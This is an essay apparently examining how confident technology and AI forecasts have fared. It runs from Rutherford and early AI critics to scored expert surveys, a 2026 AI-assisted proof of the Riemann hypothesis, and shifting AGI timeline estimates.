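Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, defended using hand-picked cases when the pool is small. If there have been only about a hundred really important technologies, including aircraft and nuclear weapons, then at least 2% of them took almost the whole world by surprise. A 2% chance of such a surprise is worth preparing for if the technology might kill everyone. Aird called this a good point, though Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes seemed to be talking about technology in general.

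The public's surprise at the atomic bomb doesn't show that experts were wrong about it, because the Manhattan Project was secret. Even Harry Truman learned of it only when he became president. Aird notes that the British, Germans and Soviets had nuclear programmes of their own, so the people best placed to judge were less surprised than the public.

Ord's conclusion is modest enough that these objections don't undermine it. He says that confident denials by eminent scientists are a reason to doubt a technology "but not to bet our lives against it". A few well-documented failures are enough to support that, though they cannot show that experts are usually too pessimistic.

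### Counting forecasts

Muehlhauser's 2012 essay opens with three failed predictions, a way of arguing he later criticised. In his 2019 review of long-range forecasting, he complained that most arguments about whether such forecasting works are purely anecdotal, with each side listing a few successes or failures that support its view.

Muehlhauser learned little from larger collections of forecasts, partly because many were too vague to judge. In 1964, for instance, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that could pass IQ tests but do nothing else would count. Other forecasts were precise, but nobody had collected the figures needed to check them. There was rarely a simple rival method to compare the forecasters with, so a high score might only mean that they had chosen easy questions. Few forecasters had much reason to try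 hard, because even the most prominent studies had apparently never gone back to check their own predictions.

*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) has the clearest figures. It examines a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which lists 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate the forecasts, and they judged about 45% accurate. The successes included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst failures.

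Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts. Muehlhauser considered whether they meant something weaker, but a second list in their book, of "less likely" innovations, allowed chances of up to about 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were likelier than that. On this reading, they were hugely overconfident and too optimistic.

That doesn't settle which error is more common, because a list of things expected to arrive can contain only errors of optimism, and a list of denials only errors of pessimism. A fair comparison would need a large set of both kinds of prediction from the same experts, collected before anyone knew the results.

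A 2013 study by Fye and colleagues looked at many technology forecasts. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes them as finding statistical evidence that long-term forecasts did worse than random guesses. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced by the study's model of random guessing. He commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts, but had trouble learning from that as well. A low success rate is also compatible with either pessimism or optimism, since a forecast can miss because the technology came earlier or later than predicted.

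Fusion power is a useful case to compare with Rutherford's. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Nobody had done so by 1975, and there were still no fusion power stations in 2005. A physicist who told Bhabha that fusion power was more than fifty years away would have been right, but correct denials like that rarely become famous quotations. Even if fusion felt far off only because it was abstract, as Muehlhauser suspected, the pessimistic prediction would still have been correct. Sceptics about everyday flying cars have been right too.

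## How have confident claims about AI's limits fared?

Muehlhauser's essay opens with a confident denial about AI, but the words he put in brackets change its meaning. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), Pólya wrote that a machine could draw "demonstrative" conclusions but never "plausible" inferences. By plausible reasoning he meant how mathematicians come to believe a theorem before they can prove it, using examples, analogies and a sense of what would fit. Pearl's work in 1988 gave computers a practical way to calculate with probabilities. That refutes the claim as the essay quotes it, but it less clearly refutes what Pólya wrote, because guessing a theorem takes more than calculating with probabilities that someone has supplied.

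### Early sceptics and early enthusiasts

For *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) read early critics of AI to see whether they would have persuaded him at the time, and found that some argued much better than others. The librarian Mortimer Taube would not have persuaded him, and Muehlhauser gave up on Taube's 1961 book after four chapters. Taube argued that machine intelligence conflicts with Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But he never seemed to explain why the theorem should stop a machine from being intelligent if it doesn't stop a brain. He also seemed to argue that machines could not learn, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play games such as checkers.

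Muehlhauser had expected little from "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, but came to think that its criticisms of 1960s AI were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. Dreyfus was careless with words, though, and often called something impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running the hand-written symbolic rules of the time. Quoted alone, such a sentence reads as a failed prediction about all computers rather than a sound criticism of one method. Unlike Rutherford, Dreyfus mostly did not mean to generalize from one method to all of them.

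Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more careful. At a panel in 1961 he said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components perform a function together, and that such machines might well be possible. In 1963 he wrote that he didn't expect spectacular results from simulated networks of nerve cells within a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology, and this prediction held up.

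Enthusiasts of the same period also made large mistakes. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was about thirty years too early. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years, if it was achieved within a century at all. In 1962 he predicted that machines would take over the most difficult problems of science in 1978. By 1970 he had pushed his estimate back, expecting an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years, but one had not been built by 2004.

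Later writers have exaggerated some of this optimism, as they did Wright's pessimism. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another AI pioneer, as promising a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky vehemently denied saying it, and a colleague said many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context. Simon's line that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years comes from a passage in which he expected people to keep an advantage in many jobs. Muehlhauser also points out that most early AI publications gave no timetable. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it, so the published forecasts may make the field look more optimistic than it was.

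A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists partly avoids that problem. Asked when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, about 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Few people would say that computers had reached that level by 2022, when the fifty years ran out. So most of the scientists expected progress too soon, and the correct answer was the one Muehlhauser complained about forty years later. The survey didn't measure the scientists' confidence, so it can't show whether the pessimists were overconfident.

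Muehlhauser's history also suggests an explanation for the scientists' pessimism that his essay leaves out. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early hopes had failed so publicly. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a 1984 panel where senior scientists warned against another round of hype. A computer scientist who called AGI distant in 2012 may have been applying what the field had learned, but that lesson only justifies doubt that AGI will arrive early.

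John McCarthy, who co-founded the field, was more modest, saying in 1977 that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take "five to 500 years". If his belief was spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, he was giving AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2027.

### Forecasts with scores

A 2016 survey lets researchers compare AI forecasts with results without relying on famous quotations. The research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, respondents gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Patrick Levermore (2023) checked the median answers about six and a half years later. He estimated that the respondents had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and he judged that ten were.

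He also gave the experts a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. Multiplying every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened their score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 would have worsened it to 0.29. This is good evidence against a general bias toward predicting too early or too late, at least over a few years. AI had moved faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in robotics and game playing.

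The scoring involved judgment. Levermore counted AI as not yet able to write a high school essay that would get high marks, while the Asterisk article *Through a Glass Darkly* treats the experts' forecast about such essays as a striking success.

The form of the question also mattered. Survey respondents gave a median answer of 40 years when asked how long it would take for human-level AI to have a 50% chance of existing, but a median chance of only 30% when asked how likely it was within 40 years. Muehlhauser's scientists might therefore have sounded less pessimistic, with the same beliefs about AI, if he had asked them when the odds would reach 50%.

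The experts gave their longest timescales for mathematics. They gave AI a 50% chance of winning the Putnam, a prestigious university mathematics competition, within 35 years, and a 50% chance of finding and proving theorems at the level of top journals within 50 years. They gave each of the other tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved within 30 years.

In a later set of forecasts, the errors differed more clearly by kind of progress. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on Metaculus, a forecasting website, with cash prizes for accuracy. By June 2023, 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias. But the forecasters had underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems, and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.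 They had also slightly overestimated economic indicators such as technology companies' market value, though this could be due to chance.

Prieto had doubts about taking this at face value, as a sign that AI was improving faster than expected while its wider effects lagged behind. The computing questions, for example, were mostly about supercomputers that run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The forecasts also weren't very good in general. About 70% beat an even spread of probability over the possible answers, but their average score was well below the site's usual level.

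In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found a much bigger miss when it checked forecasts from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events, had estimated the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the AI experts 8.6%. An AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the superforecasters were further off than the specialists. A single miss proves little, as with Fermi's ten per cent, but this one is in the same direction as the Metaculus results on benchmarks.

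Some errors have been in the other direction. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini invited readers to write down ranges for AI's future progress, because many people he met were very sure of their opinions and would have been just as sure of different ones five years earlier. In 2025 he reported that the ranges had been too narrow in both directions. Carlini had once been deeply sceptical of language models. In a March 2025 essay that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, he wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if they surpassed human experts at most economically useful thinking within three to five years, or if they only improved in "normal" ways. That is close to the wide range Muehlhauser recommended.

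### The Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP

Muehlhauser's essay contains its own test case. Its first note quotes Armstrong and Sotala on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are distributed: "How would one go about estimating how long it would take to solve?" (The note dates the conjecture to 1885, but Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859.)

The answer was 14 years. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof runs to more than 250,000 pages, according to Dupré (*Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, 2026). Alpöge also released it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib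 communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the logic.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the Metaculus forecast for a proof was about 2035 just before the announcement and had still been in the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz adds that many users don't keep their forecasts current, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. The miss doesn't show that these forecasters were overconfident, because someone who expects a proof around 2035 can still think it might come sooner. Claude gave a better example of overconfident pessimism. Asked about the next 40 days, it put the chance of a proof at 0.05%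 and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Mowshowitz thinks its biggest mistake was missing the hint in the question that someone might already have a proof.

The proof also bears on what Pólya actually wrote. Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards the right version of the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him. The argument needed a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and for a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" This is very much what Pólya meant by a plausible inference, a guess that nobody has yet proved but that seems inevitable once someone has made it.

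It is harder to say whether this came from insight or laborious work. Alpöge describes new ideas, but they came with an enormous amount of detailed work, and he dates the main advances to the six weeks between 6 October and 16 November. Armstrong and Sotala were right that nobody could predict the date. But if AI can produce many insights, a problem's need for insight is no longer much reason to expect a long wait.

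A commenter on *Overconfident Pessimism* proposed judging how far off a problem's solution is by looking at simpler problems. The commenter's example was the Lindelöf hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis about the same function. It seemed out of reach in 2012. Mathematicians had long known that the Riemann hypothesis implies the Lindelöf hypothesis, so the proof of the Riemann hypothesis settles both. The test correctly described the state of mathematics in 2012, but it could not account for a new way of doing mathematics.

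The Riemann hypothesis was part of a wider run of results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong user djbinder ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the period from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. Counterexamples, which might be easier to find than proofs, made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

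The note's other example, P versus NP, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check, and it remains open. Within a week of the Riemann announcement, prediction markets raised the odds that someone would settle it before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thought the earlier figure had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. He also thought 16% was too high for a verified answer in the remaining 37 days of 2026. Seeing a "distant" problem solved can easily make people too confident about the next one.

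### Where AGI forecasts stand

The scientists Muehlhauser describes said in 2012 that AGI was more than 50 years away. That claim can't be confirmed until 2062, though AGI's arrival before then would refute it. The absence of AGI in the first 14 years is only weak evidence for the claim. Assuming the same chance of arrival every year, someone who was 90% sure that AGI was more than 50 years away would have given a 97% chance of not seeing it by now, and someone who was 50% sure would have given 82%. What researchers have learned about AI since 2012 matters much more for judging the claim.

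Forecasts based on that knowledge have swung sharply. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, describes scepticism in 2025 that AGI would arrive early, then a sudden change in early 2026, when many experts began predicting that AI would soon drive its own rapid improvement. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had defended hand-picked cases in reply to Aird, has also changed his forecasts. He co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research around 2027. He later moved his forecast for autonomous AI research to the early 2030s and for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to about 2034, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*.

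In November 2026 his group, the AI Futures Project, moved its dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Such large, quick changes are a reason to distrust narrow ranges, including this one.

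In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan don't deny that AI is advancing quickly, and they call it transformative, but they argue that its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. AI's recent work in mathematics is of the checkable kind, since Lean can check whether a model's proof works.

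Yudkowsky thinks the checkable part of AI research is large enough to be dangerous. Mowshowitz quotes him responding to the Riemann proof by arguing that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much of AI research has results that a computer can check, and on whether skill at checkable work carries over to the rest.

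A few people still make denials as firm as those in Muehlhauser's essay. In 2025 Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under 0.1%. Her demanding definition requires an AI to match people's reliability and their ability to learn from very few examples, and she argues that today's systems fall far short of it. By May 2026 she was more confident, calling AGI "much less than 0.01% likely in the next decade" because of unsolved research problems. Both estimates came before the Riemann proof, as did her remark in the 2025 discussion that language models, despite all the text they had generated, had not yet produced a novel theoretical insight.

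Bouchard's 2025 exchange with a critic closely resembles the conversations Muehlhauser described. She thought it extremely unlikely that a new approach to AI could go from first idea to AGI within seven years, but also said that nobody can predict the content of new science. The critic replied that not knowing how long something will take is no reason to give it less than a 10% chance of happening within seven years, and pointed out that language models had gone from obscure papers to passing postgraduate exams in about that time. Bouchard accepted that she hadn't justified the claim and said it rested on an intuition from watching the field. She noted that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, broke through about four decades after its main training method was invented.

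That is a fair reason to expect a long wait, but one slow case cannot support odds of less than one in ten thousand. Even if Bouchard is right about the next decade, AGI could still arrive in the 26 years after it, in which case the scientists of 2012 would be wrong.
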